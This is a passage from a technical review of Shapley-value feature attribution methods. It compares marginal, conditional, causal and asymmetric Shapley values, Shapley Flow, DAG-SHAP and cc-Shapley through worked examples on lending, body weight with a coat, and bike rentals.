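If v(x₁) = 0, the first feature adds 0 − 0 = 0 when it comes first and 6 − 6 = 0 when it comes second. The second feature adds 6 in both orders, so the scores are (0, 6). If v(x₁) = 2, the first feature adds 2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, an average of 1. The second feature adds 6 when it comes first and 6 − 2 = 4 when it comes second, an average of 5. The scores are (1, 5).

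Asymmetric Shapley values count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If X₁ causes X₂, that leaves one order, in which X₁ adds 2 and X₂ adds 4.

| Rule and feature graph | v(nothing) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, any graph | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Conditional, any graph | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Symmetric causal, X₁ causes X₂ | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
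| Symmetric causal, X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Symmetric causal, hidden common cause | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Symmetric causal, each affects the other | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Asymmetric, X₁ causes X₂ | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Heskes and colleagues give a real example of each of the four graphs. In one, season (x₁) affects temperature (x₂), which affects bike rentals. In another, the model predicts hotel occupancy from temperature (x₁) and season (x₂), so the arrow between the features runs from x₂ to x₁. The other two graphs both use obesity and sleep apnoea, which may share a genetic cause or may each worsen the other. The data could look identical in all four situations, so no method that uses only the data and the model can tell them apart.

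In the third row of the table, the first feature's score of 1 is entirely indirect. When this feature comes first, h is 0 because f ignores x₁ and X₂ has not yet responded, so the whole change of 2 comes from X₂'s response. The second feature's score of 5 is entirely direct.

Conditional removal matches the symmetric causal values there only because f ignores x₁. Suppose instead that f = x₁ + 2·x₂, that X₁ causes X₂, and that E[X₁ | x₂] = 0.5·x₂. The prediction is now 8. Knowing x₂ = 3 raises the expected value of X₁ to 1.5, so conditional removal gives v(x₂) = 7.5. Setting X₂ to 3 leaves X₁ at its mean, so do() gives 6. The scores are (2.25, 5.75) under conditional removal, (3, 5) under the causal rule, and (2, 6) under marginal removal. Compared with the causal rule, conditional removal moves 0.75 from X₁ to X₂ because X₂ carries information about X₁.

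### Working from a partial ordering

Heskes and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect users to supply a complete causal model. In their method, the user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For each group, the user also states whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. If there is a hidden common cause, setting one member leaves the rest of the group unchanged. If the members influence one another, the rest of the group shifts to fit the new value, as under conditional removal.

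Causal Shapley values match those from the older rules in two special cases. They equal the marginal values if all the features form one group with a hidden common cause, and the conditional values if all the features form one group whose members influence one another. A user who reads marginal scores as the effects of real changes has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that no feature affects any other.

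The software package described in *shapr* (2025) takes the same inputs: a partial order and a mark for each group that has a hidden common cause. The original code could only model the features with a Gaussian distribution, as Olsen notes in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*. Causal values usually take longer to compute than marginal ones because they require sampling from conditional distributions.

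In some feature graphs, different sets of features must have the same value, so there are fewer values to compute. In the numerical example, v(x₂) equals v(both) because x₁ can reach the output only through x₂, and fixing x₂ blocks that path. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* presents an algorithm that finds all such redundant sets and computes each distinct value once. With d features, the number of distinct values ranges from d to 2^d, depending on the graph. The algorithm does not help if every feature has its own arrow into the output, as is usual for a model that uses all its inputs.

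### Two days at 13 °C

Heskes and colleagues tried their method on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained a tree-based model on seven features: the number of days since January 2011, two numbers encoding the time of year, and the temperature, "feels-like" temperature, wind speed and humidity. In their partial order, the long-term trend came first, the season second and the weather last. They assumed that the two seasonal numbers shared a hidden common cause and that the weather variables influenced each other.

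Two days in 2012 had nearly the same temperature. On 10 October it was 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On 3 December it was 13.27 °C, and the model predicted 6,241. The temperature was low for October and high for December. (The legend in Bucur's slides gives the October date as 9 October.)

Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, in almost the same way. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season. Symmetric causal values attributed them to both season and temperature, and differed between the two days.

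In the numerical example, suppose x₁ is the season and x₂ the temperature. If x₂ stays at 3 and x₁ changes from 2 to −2, a colder time of year, marginal removal still gives scores of (0, 6). The causal rule gives (−1, 7) because setting the season to −2 lowers the expected temperature to −1, which makes v(x₁) = −2. The temperature gets more credit because the day is warmer than expected for the season.

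Heskes and colleagues prefer this kind of explanation because of norm theory, a psychological account by Kahneman and Miller in which people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal in the circumstances. A mild day in December is unusual, but comparing it with the average temperature for the whole year would not show this.

The comparison illustrates the methods but does not test them, since nobody knows the correct scores for either day. Heskes and colleagues call the symmetric causal explanation more natural, but they did not ask any users, and they say user studies should check whether it meets people's needs. Marginal removal treats the two days alike, which is not a problem for a bike company that only wants to know how its model responds to a temperature reading.

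The choice of method also matters less when the features are weakly related. In a second study, Heskes and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect dementia or mild cognitive impairment from seven features, including age, education and the genetic risk factor APOE4. Marginal and symmetric causal values were quite similar. Asymmetric values gave APOE4 more weight because it received all the credit for its effect on amyloid beta, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease.

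### Asymmetric Shapley values

A year before causal Shapley values, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had brought causal knowledge into the Shapley formula by a different route. They kept conditional removal and changed the weights of the orders:

φᵢ = Σ w(order) × [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

Frye and colleagues let the user choose the weights, which must add up to 1. If the weights are unequal, the Shapley guarantee that features with equal contributions get equal scores no longer holds.

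They consider that guarantee unhelpful when one feature completely determines another. The two features then carry the same information, so symmetry splits the credit evenly between them, although the user may want to give it all to the cause. Using only orders that place causes before effects favours root causes, while using only the reverse orders favours immediate causes. A user who knows just one causal relation can rule out the orders that violate it and weight the rest equally.

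Frye and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of any feature, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Sex predicts much of the variation in marital status, occupation and working hours, and the method gives sex all the credit for that variation when sex enters first.

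For questions of discrimination, Frye and colleagues reversed the order. In one of their simulations, a university admits fewer women than men only because more women apply to the competitive department. In another, men also benefit from referrals that the data do not record. They trained a model on each dataset and counted only the orders in which department comes before gender, so the score for gender measures what gender adds once the department is known. That score was close to zero in the first simulation and clearly nonzero in the second.

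This result does not establish that the test needs a causal ordering. In the first simulation, admission depends only on the department and the test score, so a well-trained model would hardly use gender, and marginal removal would also give gender a score near zero. In the second simulation, the model would use gender as a stand-in for the missing referrals, and marginal removal would detect this. The ordering does correct conditional removal, which would otherwise attribute importance to gender because of its correlation with department.

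Conditional removal also lets asymmetric values credit a feature that has no effect on the prediction. If a hidden cause drives both features in the numerical example, no order is ruled out, and the asymmetric values of Frye and colleagues are (1, 5), even though setting the first feature would change nothing. Heskes and colleagues therefore treat the choice of orders and the choice between conditioning and do() as separate decisions. Combining restricted orders with do() gives (0, 6) in this case.

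Heskes and colleagues also found that asymmetric values can change abruptly when a user adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two yes/no features is 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 0.5, so when the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.25. If the user adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, asymmetric values use only the order in which the first feature comes first, and the scores become 0 and 0.5. Symmetric causal values stay at 0.25 each. They still see a use for asymmetric causal values where events follow a clear order in time, since people often blame the first event in a chain.

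### Shapley Flow

Every method so far gives each feature one number, and the numbers must add up to a fixed total. In the numerical example, recognising that x₁ causes x₂ therefore lowers the score of x₂ from 6 to 5, although the model and the input are the same. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object in *Shapley Flow* that a feature should not lose importance merely because the graph includes other features along the same path. Asymmetric values have a similar problem. In an example adapted from Pearl, a model uses the season, the rain, the sprinkler and the wetness of a pavement to predict whether the pavement is slippery. Asymmetric values give all the credit to the season, although turning off the sprinkler would also change the prediction.

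Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features. It compares the input with a reference case, and each arrow carries a feature's new value to the next variable. The algorithm starts at the variables without causes and follows one arrow at a time. It recalculates each variable it reaches and passes the result on before trying another route. When the model's output changes, the algorithm adds the amount of the change to the credit of every arrow on the route that led there. It then averages each arrow's credit over the possible orders of the arrows.

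In the numerical example, with X₁ causing X₂, we can write x₂ = 0.5·x₁ + u, where u stands for everything else that affects x₂. For the input (2, 3), u is 2. From a reference case with all values at zero, setting x₁ to 2 raises x₂ to 1 and the prediction to 2. Setting u to 2 then raises x₂ to 3 and the prediction to 6.

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| x₁ → x₂ | 2 |
| u → x₂ | 4 |
| x₂ → prediction | 6 |

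The credit that enters x₂ equals the credit that leaves it. This table contains both the marginal and the asymmetric scores. The marginal scores are the credit on the arrows that lead directly into the prediction, which is 6 for x₂ and 0 for x₁ because x₁ has no such arrow. The asymmetric scores are the credit on the arrows at the start of the graph, which is 2 from x₁ and 4 from u, with u's credit assigned to x₂. The symmetric causal scores, (1, 5), are the average of the marginal and asymmetric scores.

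Wang and colleagues describe this as a choice of boundary. A user can draw a line anywhere between the first causes and the output, and call everything beyond it "the model". In marginal removal, the line is just before the program. With asymmetric values, it is just after the first causes, so the processes by which features affect one another count as part of the model. In Shapley Flow, the credits on the arrows that cross any such line must add up to the whole change in the output, and an arrow must have the same credit wherever the line is. Wang and colleagues prove that only one assignment of credit satisfies these conditions together with versions of the usual Shapley rules.

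Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models, where they could calculate each feature's direct and indirect effects. One test used random graphs with ten variables, and another used health measurements from 9,932 people. Shapley Flow made no errors in either. Marginal removal had no error for direct effects but missed indirect ones, and the asymmetric and conditional values had errors for both. Shapley Flow's perfect result was guaranteed, because the correct answers came from the same graph and equations it used. Wang and colleagues also describe their health graph as an oversimplification based on their limited understanding. The tests confirm that a single number per feature loses information, but they don't show that the recovered effects are the real ones.

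For one person in the health data, the explanations disagreed about whether age raised or lowered the predicted risk of death. Marginal removal gave age a score of 0.10 towards a higher risk, and asymmetric values gave it 0.16, which included an effect through blood pressure. Conditional removal gave it −0.26. Wang and colleagues traced the negative score to orders in which blood magnesium comes before age. The person's magnesium level suggested someone older, so learning the true age lowered the predicted risk. That drop is not an effect of ageing, and a feature graph in which age comes before magnesium rules out those orders.

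### Interventions on single arrows

The credits in Shapley Flow do not add up to the prediction if we total them by feature. In the example, the arrows leaving x₁ carry 2 and those leaving x₂ carry 6, for a total of 8, but the prediction is 6. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes DAG-SHAP, which also works with arrows but produces feature scores that add up to the prediction.

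Their basic operation sets the value that one variable passes to another and leaves everything else unchanged. In the loan case, an intervention on the arrow from job to savings would let someone's savings develop as if they had a job, while the bank's form still recorded no job. An intervention on the arrow from job to program would change the form but leave their savings unchanged, the experiment Janzing and colleagues describe. Setting a person's actual job status changes the values passed along both arrows.

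DAG-SHAP intervenes on the arrows one at a time and averages each arrow's effect on the output over all orders in which a feature's incoming arrows come before its outgoing ones. A feature's score is the sum of these averages for its outgoing arrows. In the numerical example, x₁ → x₂ must come before x₂ → prediction, so the scores are (2, 4), the same as the asymmetric scores.

Asymmetric values and DAG-SHAP can differ when the cause also affects the output directly and interacts with its effect. Asymmetric values always add the cause first, so they never credit it for what it contributes once the other feature has its final value. DAG-SHAP can include that contribution because it can set the direct arrow from the cause last.

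Sun and colleagues also criticise symmetric causal values, because an effect that comes first in the order gets credit for the part of its value that came from its cause. In their example, X₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus another such number, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. For the input (1, 2), they report scores for X₁ and X₂ of 3/4 and 5/4 with symmetric causal values, and 3/2 and 1/2 with DAG-SHAP. They conclude that X₁ should receive more credit than X₂, as it does with DAG-SHAP.

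That conclusion depends on an inconsistent baseline. The calculation starts from an output of 0 but then averages over the random part of X₂. By the paper's own definition, it should start from the average output, which is 1. The symmetric causal scores are then 1/4 for X₁ and 3/4 for X₂, and the DAG-SHAP scores are 1/2 each. An even split is sensible, because X₁ and the number added to it are each 0.5 above their averages. The criticism of symmetric causal values still holds after the correction, since they give X₂ three times as much as X₁.

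Sun and colleagues also object that Shapley Flow assigns independent influence only to variables without causes, and so leaves out what a feature such as x₂ contributes on its own. The objection is only partly fair, because Wang and colleagues attached a separate noise variable to each feature in their health graph, and u serves the same purpose in the numerical example.

Sun and colleagues compared DAG-SHAP with four other methods on one simulated and two real datasets, using a neural network and a tree-based model for each. DAG-SHAP had the smallest error in all six cases. They measured error against target scores, which they computed by splitting each cause into copies, one for each of its outgoing arrows, and adding up the copies' asymmetric causal values. A method that scores arrows separately has an advantage on such a target, so the results show that DAG-SHAP agrees with one definition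 of a good explanation. Marginal removal came closer to the target scores than symmetric causal values did in three of the six cases, even though it used no feature graph.

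## The view that removal measures information and not cause

Janzing and colleagues rejected conditional removal because it gives credit to features that a program doesn't use, and Heskes and colleagues rejected it because it treats an effect as evidence about its causes. A supporter of conditional removal can accept both descriptions. On this third view, a removal score measures how much we learn from a feature, and we can learn about a cause from its effect as well as the reverse. For example, a doctor learns something about an infection from a fever, although bringing down the fever won't cure the infection.

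### The best guess from partial knowledge

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, want v(S) to resemble the model's prediction for one case when we know only the features in S. The conditional average is then the natural choice because it is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. A jobless applicant at the bank scores 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.3 with probability 0.8. Conditional removal gives 0.42, with an expected squared error of 0.058, and marginal removal gives 0.60, with an expected squared error of 0.090.

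On this view, marginal removal in Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, is only a shortcut. It is harmless when features are independent, but Aas and colleagues consider independence very rare in observational data. They warn that the explanations may be very wrong when features are strongly dependent, even for a linear model. They therefore extended Kernel SHAP to estimate the conditional distributions.

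They also propose explaining predictions by groups of dependent features. For the refused applicant, the job and the savings have a combined score of −0.30 under either rule. Grouping them removes the need to decide how to split that score, but also hides which of the two the program uses.

In simulations, Aas and colleagues found that their method came closer to the true Shapley values than Kernel SHAP did. But they define the true values by conditional removal, so this accuracy can't show that conditional removal is the right rule. The linear tests of Janzing and colleagues assumed the opposing rule, so they can't show that it is right either. The case for conditional removal is that someone who has to guess a prediction from incomplete information needs the conditional average. That reason doesn't apply to someone who wants to know how the output responds to a changed entry, because they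 aren't guessing.

### Consistency with the laws of probability

Covert and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose the bank's score estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. We can then treat the output after removal as the same kind of estimate, made from the kept features alone, and the two sets of estimates must be consistent. Of 1,000 jobless applicants, 200 have adequate savings and 800 do not. The program's scores imply that 180 of the first group and 240 of the second will repay, or 420 in total, so the estimate for a jobless applicant must be 0.42. Marginal removal gives 0.60, which implies 600 repayments from the same people.

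Covert and colleagues call a removal rule consistent with a distribution q of the features if its estimates obey Bayes' rule and the additivity of probabilities under q. They prove that, for any model and any q, only one rule is consistent:

v(S) = E_q[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

As in the bank example, the cases that match the kept features fall into separate groups according to their other features. Additivity requires the estimate for all these cases to be a weighted combination of the group estimates, and Bayes' rule determines the weights. Together, these requirements allow only one removal rule, which is conditional removal if q is the true distribution.

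Some other removal rules are consistent with distributions other than the true one. Replacing dropped features with fixed values is consistent with a population in which everyone has those values. Drawing each dropped feature separately is consistent with a population in which all features are independent. In that population, half of the bank's jobless applicants would have adequate savings. Marginal removal, as Kernel SHAP performs it, is consistent with the true distribution only if the features are independent.

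Consistent estimates can still be wrong. If the program's scores are wrong, the figure of 0.42 is wrong too. The theorem also applies only to someone who treats the output after removal as a probability of repayment given the kept features. An auditor who writes "none" on every form and gets 0.60 has not violated the laws of probability, because that figure is the result of an experiment on the program, not an estimate of how likely jobless people are to repay.

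### From average error to mutual information

Covert and colleagues then connect removal to information theory. Suppose the model is optimal, which means that f(x) = P(Y | X = x) for every input x. Conditional removal averages these probabilities over the cases that match x_S, and the result is P(Y | X_S = x_S), the best possible prediction from the kept features. Now measure the model's behaviour by its average log loss, the −ln(p) measure of error. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the value function is

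v(S) = E[ln P(Y | X_S)] = −H(Y | X_S)

H(Y | X_S) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X_S. With no features known, v is −H(Y). The difference is

v(S) − v(nothing) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S) = I(Y; X_S)

This is the mutual information between the features X_S and the label Y, the amount by which knowing X_S reduces our uncertainty about Y. It is zero only if the two are independent. It is also symmetric, since knowing Y reduces our uncertainty about X_S by the same amount, so it cannot distinguish a cause from an effect.

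Suppose the bank's scores equal the true repayment rates. Before we know anything about an applicant, the uncertainty about repayment is 0.673. Knowing the savings reduces it by 0.205, and knowing the job status reduces it by 0.069. Knowing both also reduces it by 0.205, because job status adds nothing once we know the savings. The Shapley values are therefore 0.035 for job status and 0.170 for savings. SAGE, which combines conditional removal with the error over a dataset, would give these scores. Job status has a positive score because it carries information about repayment, whether or not steady work helps people save.

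Other choices of what to measure lead to related quantities:

| What the method measures | What v(S) becomes, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a class, for one case | The probability of that class given x_S |
| Log loss, for one case | How much less surprising the true label is once we know x_S |
| Average log loss over a dataset | Mutual information between X_S and the label |
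| Average log loss against the model's own output | Mutual information between X_S and the model's output |

The first three rows require an optimal model, and Covert and colleagues concede that this assumption "rarely holds in practice". A model learns from limited data, and its form may not fit the real relationship. They argue that training still pushes a model towards the optimum, so the scores approximate the information quantities.

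The approximation can be poor. Suppose the bank's program still returns 0.9 and 0.3, but the true repayment rates are 0.7 with adequate savings and 0.5 without. The mutual information between savings and repayment is then only 0.02. The program's predictions are so overconfident that its average log loss is higher with the savings (0.772) than without them (0.673). Savings would score about −0.10, although mutual information cannot be negative.

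This problem does not affect the last row of the table, which replaces the true label with an imaginary one drawn from the model's own probabilities. Every model is optimal for predicting such labels. The savings still carry 0.205 of information about the overconfident program's output. Removal therefore measures information about the model's output for any model, but how well it measures information about the real outcome depends on how good the model is.

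Covert and colleagues recommend conditional removal for detecting hidden influences, such as bias from a sensitive attribute, and for using machine learning to discover relationships in the real world. It is easy to interpret those relationships as causal, but that interpretation can be badly wrong.

### A scale and a coat

Suppose a model estimates the body weight of people who are weighed in their coats. Let Y be a person's body weight and N the weight of their coat. Y and N are independent and normally distributed, each standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. The model has two features: the scale reading, X₁ = Y + N, and the coat's weight, X₂ = N.

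The best predictor is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers Y exactly. Coat weight has no correlation with body weight, and putting on a heavier coat doesn't change the wearer's body weight. But without coat weight, the best prediction from the reading is 0.5·x₁, with an average squared error of 0.5. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction only by removing noise from another feature.

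If a person's reading and coat are both 1 above average, the model subtracts the coat from the reading and predicts 0, the average weight. Under conditional removal, if we know only the reading, we expect half of the excess to come from the body and half from the coat, so v(x₁) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If we know only the coat, we learn nothing about the body, so v(x₂) = 0. Marginal removal fixes one entry and leaves the other at its average of 0, which gives v(x₁) = 1 and v(x₂) = −1. Causal Shapley values fall in between, because a heavier coat raises the reading but a changed reading doesn't alter the coat.

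| Rule | v(nothing) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Score of reading | Score of coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Causal, coat affects reading | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The coat's score is negative in every row. Someone who read these scores as facts about body weight would wrongly conclude that heavy coats make people lighter.

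Under conditional removal, the coat's negative score comes from collider bias, which is an association between two causes created by conditioning on their common effect. The reading is a collider because body weight and coat weight both cause it. The two weights are unrelated in the whole population, but among people with a reading of 1 they are perfectly related, because Y = 1 − N. The heavier the coat, the lighter the body must be to produce the same reading. When the coat comes first in the Shapley order, it contributes 0. When it comes after the reading, it lowers the best guess from 0.5 to 0, a contribution of −0.5. The score of −0.25 is the average of these two contributions, so collider bias produces all of it. Under marginal removal, the score is negative because the formula subtracts the coat's weight.

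*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a two-feature problem with the same structure and warns that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods with this failure cannot answer causal questions. It argues that a researcher looking for confounders must first find the features associated with the outcome, and a method that also picks out suppressors cannot do that.

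There is also experimental evidence, but it depends on how importance is defined. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the outcome. Many popular methods performed poorly on its benchmark of linear data built to match this definition. Any credit for the coat would count as an error on such a test, even when it correctly reflects what the model does.

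### Setting the context instead of observing it

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a remedy that uses a causal graph. The name stands for "causal context Shapley". Their method separates the feature under study from its context, the features that come before it in the Shapley order. It observes the feature under study but sets the context by intervention. The importance of feature Xⱼ in the context S is

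E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and the cc-Shapley value is the average of this difference over all contexts, with the usual Shapley weights. The formula contains the outcome Y where most methods have the model's output.

In the coat example, do(X₁ = 1) means that someone jams the scale at 1. The reading is then no longer evidence about anyone's body weight, so a heavy coat has nothing to explain away and contributes 0. The coat also contributes 0 without context, so its cc-Shapley value is 0. The reading by itself raises the expected body weight from 0 to 0.5. If someone first sets the coat's weight to 1, a reading of 1 implies an average body weight, and the reading contributes 0. The reading's cc-Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 0.25. The coat therefore affects the result only by changing the reading's score.

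Martin and Haufe prove that a feature's cc-Shapley value is zero if every path between the feature and the outcome in the causal graph is blocked. A collider blocks a path unless we condition on the collider or on something it affects. Setting a variable removes the arrows that lead into it, so intervening on the context cannot open a blocked path. The theorem assumes that the graph includes all common causes.

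A simpler way to give the coat zero would be to score each feature by its association with the outcome, ignoring all the others. That approach fails when features matter only in combination, as when an outcome is 1 if exactly one of two coins lands heads. The cc-Shapley method gives credit to both coins. (Martin and Haufe illustrate this point with the product of two coin flips, which doesn't work, because a single head already raises the expected product from 0.25 to 0.5.)

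We need to observe the feature under study when the features are effects of the outcome, as symptoms are effects of a disease. If we also set that feature by intervention and ask what happens to Y, both the reading and the coat score 0, since neither affects body weight. Treating the two roles differently means that the scores no longer add up to the prediction. In the coat example they total 0.25, although the prediction equals the average.

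### Scores that vanish or reverse

Martin and Haufe's main example is a blood test for diabetes, taken by patients who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The simulated glucose value is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes. Breakfast has no influence on who has the disease, but it changes the meaning of the test. After an average breakfast (C = 60), a glucose value of 130 implies a 21% probability of diabetes. After a very light one (C = 10) the same value implies more than 99%, and after a very heavy one (C = 110) less than 0.1%. Ordinary Shapley values, which Martin and Haufe compute from the best possible predictions and which therefore match conditional removal, give high carbohydrate intake a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. Its cc-Shapley value is zero.

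In a second simulation, the score for a high body mass index is negative with ordinary Shapley values and positive with cc-Shapley values. The probability of diabetes rises from 12% at a body mass index of 25 to 27% at 35. Both diabetes and body mass index affect the two blood measurements that serve as the other features. Once the blood measurements are known, a high body mass index can explain high values without diabetes, so its ordinary Shapley score is evidence against the disease. Its cc-Shapley score is evidence for diabetes, which is correct given how the simulation produces the disease.

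Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each, and examined how a second feature changed the regression coefficient of a first. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its value without context, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged. For this test, an algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, which is possible for linear models whose noise is not Gaussian.

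Their one real dataset contains protein concentrations in cells, with a causal graph from earlier research. The task was to predict the level of the protein PKA from the levels of seven others.

| Data | Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated test after breakfast | Carbohydrate intake | Negative for high intake | Zero |
| Simulated blood measurements | Body mass index | Negative for high values | Positive for high values |
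| Proteins | PKC | Mixed or negative | Slightly positive, as without context |
| Proteins | P38 | Often negative for high values | Closer to its score without context |
| Proteins | Jnk | Similar to its score without context | Similar to its score without context |

The two diabetes simulations illustrate the method but do not test it independently, because Martin and Haufe gave the method the causal structure that produced the data. For the body mass index, the cc-Shapley value must equal the score without context, since changing a blood measurement affects neither the disease nor the index. In the protein study, Martin and Haufe fitted equations to the published graph and scored data generated from those equations. The correct scores are unknown, so the study shows that the choice of method matters for realistic data, but not which scores are right.

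### A model that uses a suppressor

One reply to all of these examples is that the weight model subtracts the coat, so an explanation of the model should include that. If a clerk enters 2 for the coat instead of 1, the output falls by 1. An engineer who saw a score of zero for the coat might ignore a faulty coat sensor that was making every prediction wrong. Martin and Haufe do not deny this. They designed their scores to describe the process behind Y and deliberately left out the details of any particular model.

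Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offer a way to state the disagreement precisely. They distinguish several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant and argue that none is universally correct. The coat and the bank's job entry come out as near opposites, assuming again that the bank's scores equal the true repayment rates:

| Question | Coat weight | Job status |
|---|---|---|
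| Does the model's formula use it? | Yes | No |
| Is it informative about the outcome on its own? | No | Yes |
| Does it add information once we know the other feature? | Yes | No |
| Does the lowest achievable error rise without it? | Yes, from 0 to 0.5 | No |
| Would changing it change the outcome? | No | Yes, if jobs lead to savings and savings to repayment |

A Shapley value based on information averages the answers to the second and third questions. The job's 0.035 comes entirely from the second and the coat's credit entirely from the third, so a nonzero score is not enough to tell which kind of information a feature carries. Raskutti and colleagues add that a zero score can also be ambiguous, because a feature's contributions in different contexts may have opposite signs and cancel. They advise against benchmarking methods against one another unless the methods target the same sense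 of relevance.

The reply therefore shows that crediting a suppressor is not always a mistake, but the credit is still not safe to act on. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that suppressors may clash with what an expert expects, so one who sees coat weight near the top of a list could suspect a fault in a sound model. The paper also warns that counterfactual explanations can recommend changing a suppressor even though this would not affect the real outcome. "With a heavier coat, your estimated weight would have been lower" is true if only the coat entry changes. If the person actually put on a heavier coat, the reading would rise by the coat's extra weight and the estimate would not change.

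## Whether the thing explained is the program or the world

Typing a heavier coat into the weight model and putting one on are both interventions, the first on the model's input and the second on what the person is wearing. People use the word "feature" for both the input and the clothing, and this causes much of the disagreement between the three views. Lending is more complicated because a bank cares about whether the borrower repays as well as about the score.

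### Three questions about one applicant

Suppose a bank's program predicts the percentage chance that an applicant will repay, using income and savings in thousands of dollars:

score = 25 + 0.5 × income + savings

The bank lends to applicants who score 65 or more. The average applicant earns 50 thousand, has savings of 20 thousand and scores 70. Each extra thousand of income raises savings by 0.4 thousand. One applicant earns 30 thousand, has savings of 10 thousand, scores 50 and is refused. What difference would an income of 50 thousand make?

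If someone overwrites the income entry and leaves the savings entry at 10, the score rises by 10 points to 60, and the bank still refuses. If the applicant's real income rises to 50, their savings grow to 18, so the program receives two new values. The score then rises by 18 points to 68, and the bank lends.

Whether the applicant would also become more likely to repay depends on facts the program does not contain. Suppose people with well-off relatives tend to earn more, and also repay more often because the relatives help in a bad month. The program has no entry for relatives, so income partly stands in for them. Suppose 0.2 of the 0.5 points per thousand of income is the effect of income itself, and the other 0.3 reflects the relatives. A pay rise does not change who the applicant's relatives are, so the chance of repayment rises by 0.2 × 20 + 8 = 12 points, to 62%.

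| What changes | What we measure | Effect of going from 30 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The income entry | The score | +10 |
| The real income | The score | +18 |
| The real income | The chance of repayment | +12 |

(Changing only the entry has no effect on repayment, which is one reason lenders ask for payslips.)

The program is accurate in the ordinary sense, since 68% of people who earn 50 and have saved 18 do repay. Its prediction is wrong only for people whose income someone has raised from outside, and the bank would be lending to them below its own threshold.

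The last two rows of the table would agree under three conditions: the program gives the true average outcome for every combination of features, the outcome affects none of the features, and no hidden cause affects both a feature and the outcome. In that case

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

because a given set of feature values then implies the same chance of repayment whether the values arose naturally or by intervention. The relatives break the third condition. A leak breaks the second: Flaxman and colleagues added a noisy copy of the outcome to data from a marketing experiment, and SHAP ranked it as the most important feature. That ranking correctly describes the classifier, which relied on the copy, but altering the copy would not change what any customer did.

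### The same operator in two causal models

Marginal removal also has a structural causal model behind it. For the bank's program it reads:

income entry ← noise₁
savings entry ← noise₂
score ← 25 + 0.5 × income entry + savings entry

The two noise terms may be correlated, since high earners save more, but neither entry appears in the other's equation. Setting the income entry to 30 replaces the first equation and leaves the second alone. Average savings stay at 20 and the average score is 60, exactly as under marginal removal. The causal Shapley value uses a different model:

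income ← noise₁
savings ← 0.4 × income + noise₂
score ← 25 + 0.5 × income + savings

Setting income to 30 now lowers average savings to 12 and the average score to 52. Both calculations apply do() correctly.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, wrote out the program-only model for neural networks. Each neuron becomes a variable with its own equation, and substituting the hidden layers' equations into the output equation leaves only inputs and output. An unobserved cause may affect several inputs, but no input affects another. They defend this last assumption for images by noting that someone can paint over part of a picture without changing the neighbouring pixels. Their score for an input at a given value is the average output when the input is set to that value, minus the mean of these averages over the input's whole range. They set one input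 at a time, so the scores need not add up to the prediction.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also identify programs for which the assumption fails. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, may use its output at one step as an input at the next, so earlier inputs affect later ones. The same can happen in more ordinary software. If the bank's system calculated a debt-to-income ratio from the income entry, overwriting the income would change the ratio too. A program audit may therefore need a small causal graph of its own, which the auditor can derive from the code.

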